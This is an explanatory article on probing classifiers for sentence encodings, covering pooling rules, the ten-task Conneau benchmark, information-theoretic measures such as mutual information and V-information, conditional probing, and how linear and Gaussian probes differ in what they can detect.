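# How reliably probing classifiers recover linguistic attributes from sentence encodings

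## Sentence encodings, linguistic attributes and probes

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a linguistic attribute of a sentence from the numbers a neural network computes for that sentence. A linguistic attribute is any property a person or a parser can label, such as the tense of the main verb, the number of the subject (singular or plural) or the depth of the parse tree. When a probe predicts the attribute well on new sentences, researchers commonly conclude that the network "encodes" it. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the kind of probe, the data and the baseline used to judge the score.

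People can't interpret the numbers in a sentence encoding directly, so researchers use probes. Earlier work compared two networks by using their output in a larger application, such as sentiment classification, and seeing which application did better. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, considered that comparison too coarse because an application can succeed for many reasons at once. A probe tests for one simple property at a time.

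### From a sentence to one vector

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, for every token. Longer sentences therefore yield more vectors, but a probe needs an input of fixed size. Researchers solve this by pooling, which combines the token vectors into a single vector of fixed length called a sentence encoding.

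If a three-word sentence has the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), keeping the last state gives (2, 4). Taking the maximum in each dimension gives (3, 4), which is not the vector of any of the three words. Taking the mean gives (2, 2). BERT, a widely used network from 2018, and models like it place a special classification token at the start of every input, and that token's vector can also represent the whole sentence.

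The choice depends partly on how the network works. Most text-generating models are causal, meaning they compute each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore draw on the whole sentence, which is why *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses it throughout. Averaging the vectors treats all tokens equally and so dilutes a signal that only a few carry. Taking the maximum keeps such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains.

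Pooling changes probe scores. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three language models, using the same linear probe each time. On concepts of moderate difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Most of the texts were passages of 300 to 500 tokens, so the gap may well be smaller for single sentences. Even so, a probing score describes a network together with a layer and a pooling rule, and a low score with one rule does not show how much information another would have kept.

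Much of the evidence on probes comes from vectors of single words in context rather than from sentence encodings. The English verb "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", and a model such as BERT computes a different vector for it in each. Older methods such as word2vec give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, probed contextual word vectors for attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. Their probe receives the vector of the word that carries the attribute. Probing a sentence encoding is harder, because the main verb's tense must still be recoverable after pooling with every other word, including other verbs in other tenses. Results on word vectors therefore show how a type of probe behaves, but not directly what a sentence encoding contains.

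### One experiment from start to finish

The Tense task comes from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. The probe uses the sentence encoding to classify the main clause's verb as present or past. In "The driver stopped because the road floods every spring", the correct answer is past because the main verb is "stopped", and the tense of "floods" doesn't matter.

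Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to find each sentence's main verb and its form. They divided the sentences into 100,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. No main-verb form occurs in more than one set. Otherwise, a probe could score well by memorizing the tense of individual verb forms, such as "stopped", without detecting tense in general.

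Next, the researchers run every sentence through the encoder and store the resulting vectors. The encoder's weights stay frozen for the rest of the experiment. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. If training the probe also changed the encoder, a good score might show only that the encoder can learn tense when trained to.

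The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of the 100,000 training sentences as closely as possible. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as the size of a more complex probe. The probe then classifies the test sentences, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

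That accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. The simplest is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the vector and always answers with the most frequent class. The Tense data contain as many past as present sentences, so the baseline is 50%. In other tasks it can be much lower or higher. Adi and colleagues had a baseline of 20.1% in a sentence-length task with eight classes. For Latin word vectors, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of slightly over 65%, about the same as the average majority baseline of 65%.

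The majority-class baseline is easy to beat. Conneau and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence length alone, on word counts and on averaged static word vectors, and they probed encoders with random, untrained weights. One of them checked 200 test sentences by hand for each parser-labelled task and judged the parser right on 85% of the Tense sentences. Probe accuracy can exceed that figure, because a probe can learn the parser's systematic errors as well as the tense.

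*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) follows the same steps on a different scale, probing the open language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for past, present and future tense. The researchers summed the token vectors, divided by the square root of the sentence length, and trained a linear probe on a pool of 1,543 labelled sentences, some of them machine-written to fill out rare classes. On 281 test sentences, the best probes reached the maximum F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 1.0. The task was easier in one respect, because the researchers kept only sentences with a single, unambiguous combination of tense and aspect, so the probe never had to pick the main verb's tense out of several.

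### Where the method came from

In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word vectors. A year later, other researchers applied the method to the internal states of a translation system. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how well each classifier could predict the object in the picture.

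Adi and colleagues applied the approach to sentence encodings at about the same time. They drew 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and set three tasks, which were to predict a sentence's length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two given words comes first. They compared averaged word vectors with the final state of an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word) that they had trained to reproduce its input. Two design choices limit what their scores show about sentence encodings in general. They took the probe sentences from the encoders' own training data because they expected the encodings to be at their best there, and they gave the probe word vectors alongside the sentence vector in the word-content and word-order tasks.

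### The ten-task benchmark

Conneau and colleagues designed ten tasks to remove this second complication. The sentence encoding is the only input in every task, and each task has 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test sentences. They sorted the tasks into three groups, by whether solving them requires only the surface of the sentence, its syntax or some information about its meaning.

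| Task | Group | What the probe must predict | Classes | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | Surface | Number of words, in ranges | 6 | 20.0% |
| WC | Surface | Which of 1,000 chosen words occurs | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| BShift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 | 50% |
| TreeDepth | Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | 8 | 17.9% |
| TopConst | Syntactic | Sequence of the largest phrases | 20 | 5.0% |
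| Tense | Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 2 | 50% |
| SubjNum | Semantic | Number of the main clause's subject | 2 | 50% |
| ObjNum | Semantic | Number of the main clause's direct object | 2 | 50% |
| SOMO | Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 2 | 50% |
| CoordInv | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 | 50% |

The paper describes all the sets as balanced, with equal numbers in each class, but its baselines show that the classes are only roughly equal in three tasks. For example, TreeDepth has a majority baseline of 17.9%, while eight equal classes would give 12.5%.

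In the TreeDepth task, a probe predicts the number of levels between the root of the parse tree and its deepest word. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating length. To prevent this, Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences so that depth no longer correlated with length. One of their examples opens "But right now, for the time being, my past, my fears" and ends "were my business". It has 22 tokens but a depth of only five, because most of its phrases are side by side rather than nested.

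SOMO, short for "semantic odd man out", alters sentences by replacing a word with one that usually does not fit. In one example, "was real or a ploy" becomes "was real or a spoonful". The replacement forms word pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so a classifier cannot identify altered sentences just by counting rare pairs. Some replacements happen to fit. In one altered sentence, a man pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork, and nothing about the sentence is clearly wrong.

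CoordInv uses sentences made of two joined clauses, such as "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". The altered version swaps the clauses: "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". Both versions are grammatical and contain the same words, so they differ only in how the thought flows from one clause to the next.

Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the syntactic and semantic groups is loose. They put tense and number with the semantic tasks because a model that treats words as whole units cannot use endings such as "-ed" and has to rely on what the sentence denotes.

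### Which encoders researchers probe now

The encoders in the 2018 benchmark were recurrent and convolutional networks with roughly 4 to 12 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues later ran linear probes for the benchmark's tasks on every layer of OPT and Pythia, two families of open language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) adapted four of the tasks to French and Chinese by translating the sentences and recomputing labels where the translation could have changed them. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) left out BShift and SOMO because its encoder depends on a parser and half of the sentences in those tasks are deliberately malformed.

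Li and Kim (2026) set a new task in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They probed 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, for whether a sentence is grammatical. Their sentence encoding is the vector of the final token, which is always a punctuation mark. They subtracted the average vector for that token so that the probe could not use the difference between a full stop and a question mark.

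Some networks are built only to produce sentence encodings, mostly for search and for comparing texts. These networks also differ in how they pool token vectors. Multilingual-E5 averages them, while Qwen3 Embedding uses the state of a marker at the end of the input (*Evaluating Embedding Generalization*, 2025). Others, such as NV-Embed, remove the causal restriction during training so that every token has access to the whole sentence (*Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, 2026). In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used a linear probe to estimate how many separate propositions a sentence contains. The probe worked as well on a small averaging encoder from 2021 as on Qwen3 Embedding from 2025.

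### Three families of probe, two kinds of error

Three types of probe are common in this literature. A linear probe separates the classes using a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions, as in the Tense experiment above. A Gaussian probe fits a normal distribution to the vectors of each class and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable class for a new vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, which allow curved boundaries between classes.

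Any probe can seem to detect an attribute that the encoder does not supply. A probe has its own weights, often fitted on many labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what it memorised in training. Alain and Bengio warned early on that very large networks can fit even random labels, and that a probe that did the same would produce meaningless measurements. A probe can also score well by picking up another property that happens to accompany the attribute.

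A probe can also miss an attribute that is there. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from an encoding, the encoding lacks that property, or at least lacks it in a useful form. In the 2018 benchmark, one encoder trained to reproduce its input sentence scored just 17.5% on WC, while the same architecture with random weights scored 88.8%. The trained encoder's output presumably holds a good deal of information about the sentence's words, since a network learns to rebuild the sentence from it. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the information might be there in a complex form that their probe could not easily extract.

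*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on which probes were tried. If only a linear probe has failed, the attribute may still be encoded in a way that a weighted sum cannot separate.

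## What it means for an attribute to be encoded

Early probing papers used "encoded" loosely. When a probe scored well, they credited the vectors with "quality", "readability" or "extractability", terms that Belinkov notes often appear without precise definitions. These terms can mean at least three things. One is that the vector carries information about the attribute, so that someone with unlimited data and computing power could use it to improve their guesses. Another is that a stated family of probes, such as linear probes, can decode the attribute from the vector. A third is that the encoder made the attribute easier to decode from the vector than from the raw sentence. A vector can fully meet the first condition but neither of the others.

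### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory makes the claim about carrying information exact. The entropy of an attribute T is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values t. Past and present are equally common in the Tense task, so the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% of the sentences were in the past tense, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "past" would usually be right.

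The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Suppose an encoder produces a single number for each sentence, positive for half of the sentences and negative for the rest. Sentences with a positive number are in the past tense 90% of the time, and those with a negative number are in the present tense 90% of the time. Knowing the sign reduces the uncertainty about tense from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the sign carries 0.53 bits of information about tense. It would carry 0 bits if it were unrelated to tense and 1 bit if it always matched the tense.

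For real encodings nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate them with a probe. A probe gives each class a probability, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct class. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains that this loss equals the conditional entropy plus a penalty for any mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Because the penalty is never negative, subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. In the example, a probe that assigns a probability of 80% where the true probability is 90% has a loss of 0.52 bits, so the estimate is 0.48 bits instead of 0.53.

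The subtraction matters because a low loss alone doesn't show that an encoding carries information about an attribute. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) shows this with two artificial targets. Let X be a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, so its entropy is 3.32 bits. The first target is always 0. The second equals X with probability one half and is 0 otherwise. A probe that receives X predicts the first target perfectly, although X carries no information about it. The probe is wrong about half of the time on the second target, even though X carries 1.66 bits about it.

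Ustaomeroglu and colleagues present this as a weakness of probing. It is a serious problem for raw loss and raw accuracy, but much less so for a score that subtracts the loss from the target's entropy. The constant target has no entropy, so its score is zero. The other target has an entropy of 2.66 bits and a best possible loss of 1 bit, so its score is the correct 1.66 bits. The same problem arises with lopsided linguistic attributes. If 99% of sentences are in the active voice, a probe can be 99% accurate while the vector carries at most 0.08 bits about voice.

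### Why an encoder loses almost nothing

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing means estimating mutual information, researchers know the answer before they train a probe. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. An encoder computes its vector R from the sentence S alone, so R cannot carry more information about the attribute T than S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

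The other premise is that the encoder gives different sentences different vectors. Each vector then belongs to exactly one sentence, so the sentence is a function of the vector. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction, I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal.

In the Tense task, a parser computes every label from the sentence alone, so the sentence determines the label. Any encoder that gives different sentences different encodings therefore preserves the full bit of information about tense, even if it is untrained. The same is true of tree depth, subject number and any other attribute a parser can compute.

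Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In terms of mutual information, a probe that learns the task itself is no different from one that finds the attribute in the vector, although many researchers prefer simple probes because they fear a complex one will learn the task.

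To defend the premise that different sentences get different vectors, Pimentel and colleagues argued that an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the premise for the last-token vectors of causal language models. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting of the weights for which the two texts get different vectors. Random starting weights therefore avoid the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

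Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart. They compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The closest two vectors in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

The proof ignores the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number, but a few after rounding to 4 bits. The premise seems to hold for last-token encodings from current language models, but it fails for some older encoders. For example, the average of static word vectors is identical for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", so it loses whatever depends on word order.

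### A reversible scrambling

A linear probe might predict tense almost perfectly from a sentence encoding. If the encoding's numbers are then encrypted with a secret key, different vectors remain different, because anyone with the key can undo the encryption. The mutual information with tense is therefore still exactly 1 bit. But a probe that cannot break the cipher will do no better than chance on new sentences, however many layers it has.

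Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a simpler example, in which an encoder assigns each sentence an arbitrary serial number and still carries as much information about every linguistic attribute as BERT does.

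Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a text from a network's internal states. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small without an error. The algorithm needs the vector of every token, and it runs the network to check candidate words. The last token's vector alone also identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from that vector to future work.

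The measurements in Pimentel and colleagues' own paper support the same conclusion. They estimated how much information word vectors from a multilingual BERT carry about parts of speech in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 MLP probes for each estimate. For comparison, they made the same estimates for static word vectors from fastText. BERT's vectors can't carry less information than fastText's, because the word itself can be recovered from BERT's vectors. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. It was 0.16 bits higher in English but 0.13 bits lower in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. If they are right, even their most powerful probes partly measured how easy the vectors are to learn from.

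They concluded that looking for syntax in these vectors makes little sense if that means measuring mutual information, and that researchers should instead define "ease of extraction", a task they left open. Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. The encryption example favours Hewitt and colleagues' reading, because a useful probing score should fall when someone scrambles the vector, and mutual information does not fall.

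The puzzle also arises outside probing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and a short learning algorithm. Classical information theory implies that training added almost no information, since the trained program follows from those few inputs. To solve this, the paper defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

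### Information that a family of probes can use

Xu and colleagues had already defined a quantity of this kind, V-information. V stands for a predictive family, a set of functions that each turn an input into probabilities for the attribute's values. All linear probes together form one such family. The family must also allow its members to ignore the input: any prediction that a member can make for some input must be available as a fixed prediction for all inputs. The definitions then follow those of ordinary information theory:

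- Hᵥ(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can achieve when it receives the vector R.
- Hᵥ(T) is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can achieve without the vector.
- Iᵥ(R → T) = Hᵥ(T) − Hᵥ(T | R) is the V-information from R to T.

If the probe family V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be far lower. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The sentence is in the past tense when the numbers are equal and in the present tense when they differ. The two numbers together determine the tense, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them helps predict the tense. The best linear probe gives each tense a probability of 50% for every sentence, so the V-information for linear probes is zero.

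Adding a third number to the vector, the product of the other two, raises the V-information for linear probes to 1 bit, because this number is 1 for every past sentence and −1 for every present one. The mutual information does not change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a vector that encodes an attribute in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information.

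Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because the computation only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it, but computation can increase V-information, which is a different quantity.

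The drawback of this solution is that the score depends on V as well as on the vector. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the vector is organised. A positive result with linear probes supports the hypothesis that a weighted sum can recover the attribute.

The amount of training data also matters, because V-information is defined by the best function in the family, and a probe trained on a few hundred sentences may not come close to it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, which typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex families. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds the limited data into the measure itself. Its version of mutual information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality either. Selectivity and description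 length also take account of how a probe gets its score. A claim that an attribute is decodable is therefore complete only if it includes the family of probes, the amount of data and the baseline.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that one standard version of V-information, which uses linear predictions and squared error, depends on the units of a numerical target. Converting the target from metres to centimetres multiplies its values by 100 and the V-information by 10,000, although the vector is no more informative than before. This problem does not affect most probing tasks, because they predict class labels such as past and present, which have no units. It would affect a probe that predicts sentence length or tree depth as a number.

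### What the encoder adds

To show that an encoder made an attribute easier to decode, researchers need to compare the encoder's vector with something closer to the raw sentence. A linear probe can't take a string of letters as input, so they have to represent the sentence in a simple numerical format, such as word counts or static word vectors. They usually train one probe on the encoding R and another on this baseline B, then subtract B's score from R's.

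Hewitt and colleagues show how comparing an encoding's probing score with a baseline's can mislead. Most words have one usual part of speech, which a probe can predict from a static word vector, the baseline here. An encoding that recorded the part of speech only where it differed from the usual one would score worse than this baseline, even though it would contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

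Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. One receives B and R joined end to end, and the other receives B joined to a row of zeros of the same length as R. The difference in their losses estimates the conditional V-information:

Iᵥ(R → T | B) = Hᵥ(T | B) − Hᵥ(T | B, R)

The encoding now gets credit for whatever it adds and no penalty for what it leaves out.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both simple subtraction and conditional probing on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two contextual layers on top of a layer of static word vectors. By subtraction, the first contextual layer added 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second added 0.16, which suggested that the information fades with depth. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information that the static vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa,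 a network similar to BERT, conditional probing also found that part-of-speech information lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had indicated.

Only one of the five tasks used a sentence encoding. In that task, the probe received the average of a sentence's word vectors and classified the sentence, taken from a film review, as positive or negative. The choice of method made almost no difference to the results. ELMo's two layers scored 0.18 and 0.13 bits with subtraction, and 0.17 and 0.13 bits with conditional probing.

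### Information that the system itself can exploit

All these definitions concern what an outside observer can get from a vector. *Representation in large language models* distinguishes this from what the system containing the vector can do with it. In that paper, an internal state carries information about a feature if the two have nonzero mutual information. The system can exploit that information if its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content. For example, someone who can navigate by a street map of Toronto can exploit its information, but someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk cannot. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but that information is irrelevant to navigation.

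A probe's success does not settle whether the network can use the information, because the probe may be better at extracting it. The paper therefore uses small linear probes, on the grounds that a deep network can learn anything such a probe can learn. But the network's later layers have fixed weights, and they may not have learned to read tense from the vector even though they could have. The paper says that finding out whether they did will probably require altering the network's internal state and observing its behaviour.

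When researchers make a sentence encoding by averaging a network's token vectors, no layer of that network receives the average. Only a separate system, such as a search engine that compares encodings, could use it.

The family of functions must also be restricted when researchers intervene on the network. In causal abstraction, they overwrite part of a network's internal state and check whether its output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One of those assumptions is again that different inputs produce different internal states. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched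 an algorithm for a simple grammatical task, even though they could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

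## What linear and Gaussian probes can detect

A linear probe can distinguish classes only if they lie mostly on different sides of a flat boundary. A Gaussian probe can also use differences in how widely the classes are spread, but it assumes that each class is normally distributed, which is often untrue of real encodings.

### Four probes and their boundaries

Suppose a probe has to decide from a sentence encoding x whether the sentence is in the past or the present tense. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, is the weighted sum from the Tense experiment. With weights w and a constant b, its formula is:

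p(past | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability is one half wherever w·x + b = 0. In two dimensions those points form a straight line, and in higher dimensions a flat surface called a hyperplane. Training searches for the w and b that best fit the labels, without assuming how the vectors are distributed within each class.

The difference-in-means probe needs no such search. Its weights are the average past-tense vector μ₁ minus the average present-tense vector μ₀:

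w = μ₁ − μ₀

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. They used it to classify factual statements as true or false from the internal states of LLaMA-2 models. If the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the probe assigns each sentence to the nearer average, and the boundary is the hyperplane that bisects the line between them at a right angle.

A Gaussian probe describes each class by a normal distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every dimension and the extent to which each pair of dimensions varies together. It computes a score for each class, with π as the class's share of the data, and picks the class with the higher score:

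s(x) = log π − ½ log |Σ| − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The last term is a squared distance from the class mean, measured relative to how much the class varies in that direction. If both classes share one covariance matrix, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel when the two scores are compared. The rule then reduces to a weighted sum with a flat boundary:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), b = −½ w·(μ₁ + μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

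Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, so the quadratic terms cancel and the boundary between two classes is linear. Quadratic discriminant analysis gives each class its own covariance matrix, so the quadratic terms remain and the boundary is curved. In two dimensions it can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. Below, "Gaussian probe" means quadratic discriminant analysis. Gaussian process probes are a different method, which *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) uses to measure how uncertain a probe's judgement is.

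The factor Σ⁻¹ can make a large difference to accuracy. For example, in an encoding of two numbers, x₁ might average 1 for past sentences and −1 for present ones, while x₂ averages 0 for both. Suppose both numbers also vary for reasons unrelated to tense, such as topic, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The mass-mean probe uses only x₁ and is right 84% of the time. The probe with a shared covariance matrix computes x₁ − 0.8x₂ and is right 95% of the time. Although x₂ can't predict tense on its own, subtracting 0.8x₂ removes much of the irrelevant variation in x₁. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction.

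The weights are a poor guide to where an attribute is stored, since x₂ gets a large weight although tense doesn't affect it. Marks and Tegmark raise this objection to logistic regression. When another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the direction of truth, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the direction of truth to avoid interference. They recommend the plain difference in means for finding that direction, and the version with Σ⁻¹ for classifying data like the training data. In their experiments, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, including on datasets unlike the training set.

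### Classes that differ only in spread

Suppose each sentence is encoded as a single number, and past and present sentences are equally common. Both classes are normally distributed around 0, with a variance of 1 for the past and 9 for the present. A value far from 0 in either direction suggests the present tense.

The difference in means is zero here, so the mass-mean probe cannot separate the classes. Logistic regression does no better. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from vectors, proves that for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimises, the best linear predictor is a constant exactly when all classes have the same mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average score. If the classes have the same mean, any weighted sum gives them the same average score, so predicting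 that score for every sentence does at least as well. The best weight is therefore zero, the predicted probability is 50% for every sentence, and the accuracy is 50%. A balanced training sample would produce a small weight by chance, but the threshold would then lie close to 0 and split both classes in half.

A threshold chosen directly for accuracy does better. Labelling every value above 1.57 as present and everything else as past gets 94% of the past sentences and 30% of the present ones right, an average of 62%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC. If every vector in one class is 0, while 90% of those in the other are −1 and 10% are 9, both means are 0, but 90% of the time a random member of the all-zero class ranks above a random member of the other class. In the tense example, the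 AUROC stays at 0.5 because both distributions are symmetric. Whether a linear probe can detect an attribute therefore depends on how success is measured.

The Gaussian probe compares the heights of the two bell curves, which cross at −1.57 and 1.57. It labels values between those points as past and values outside them as present. This is correct for 88% of past sentences and 60% of present ones, an average of 74%, and no probe can do better on these data. Logistic regression would also reach 74% if the encoding included x², because the log-odds of the present tense, (4/9)x² − log 3, are a weighted sum of x² and a constant.

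### Clusters and outliers

A linear probe can also outperform a Gaussian one. Suppose half of the past-tense sentences have the value −4 and half have 0, while 90% of the present-tense sentences have the value 1 and 10% have 41. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes perfectly, and logistic regression finds one.

The Gaussian probe fits a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 2 to the past class, and one with mean 5 and standard deviation 12 to the present class. The outliers at 41 widen the present-tense curve so much that the past-tense curve is about twice as high at the value 1. The probe therefore labels nine tenths of the present sentences as past, and its accuracy is 55%. The mass-mean probe and the probe with a shared covariance matrix make the same mistakes, because their threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.5. Three linear probes score 100%,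 55% and 55% on the same data, so describing a probe only as "linear" omits details that can affect its accuracy.

Real vectors also depart from a Gaussian distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two dimensions of fastText word vectors that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but clearly not jointly Gaussian. Their Gaussian probe did not favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution. They had chosen the Gaussian as a default because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

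### Why the covariance needs a prior

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. A covariance matrix for them has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries, because it is symmetric. Adding the 768 means gives 296,064 numbers for each class.

| Probe, for two classes and 768 dimensions | Boundary | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Flat | 769 |
| Mass-mean | Flat | 1,536 |
| Gaussian, one shared covariance | Flat | 296,833 |
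| Gaussian, one covariance per class | Quadratic | 592,129 |

The gap in parameter count widens with longer vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, the vector size in Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters and the Gaussian probe has almost 16.8 million.

The Gaussian probe becomes inaccurate with few examples, and with too few its score cannot be computed. A sample of N vectors varies in at most N − 1 directions. The Latin training data of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues contain 138 words with imperfective aspect, so the sample variance is zero in at least 631 of BERT's 768 directions. The covariance matrix Σ therefore has no inverse, which the score requires. In effect, the fitted distribution would assign zero probability to any new word that deviated even slightly in one of those directions.

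Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a prior, a probability distribution over possible means and covariances that they set before fitting. They then use the values that are most probable given both the prior and the data. Apart from a small term for the distance between the class mean and the prior mean, their estimate is:

Σ* = (Λ₀ + S) / (N + 2d + 4)

Here S is N times the sample covariance, d is the number of dimensions, and Λ₀ is a diagonal matrix of each dimension's variance. Adding Λ₀ gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists.

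The same formula shrinks the variances of small classes. With 768 dimensions, 2d + 4 is 1,540 regardless of the number of examples. For the 138 Latin words, each estimated variance is only about 8% of the sample variance, compared with 84% for the 8,129 present-tense words in the English data. A distribution that is too narrow should make the probe overconfident about rare classes.

### Which dimensions carry the attribute

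Ordinary probing tests whether an attribute is predictable from a vector. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues accepted all these parameters because they also wanted to learn which of the vector's dimensions make the attribute predictable, and whether there are few of them or many. They call this intrinsic probing, and most probing papers don't attempt it.

There are far too many sets of 50 dimensions to try them all, so they used a greedy search. It first picks the dimension that predicts the attribute best on its own, then the one that most improves the prediction when added to the first, and so on. Even this requires scoring more than 37,000 sets to select 50 dimensions out of 768. A logistic regression or MLP probe would have to be retrained for each set.

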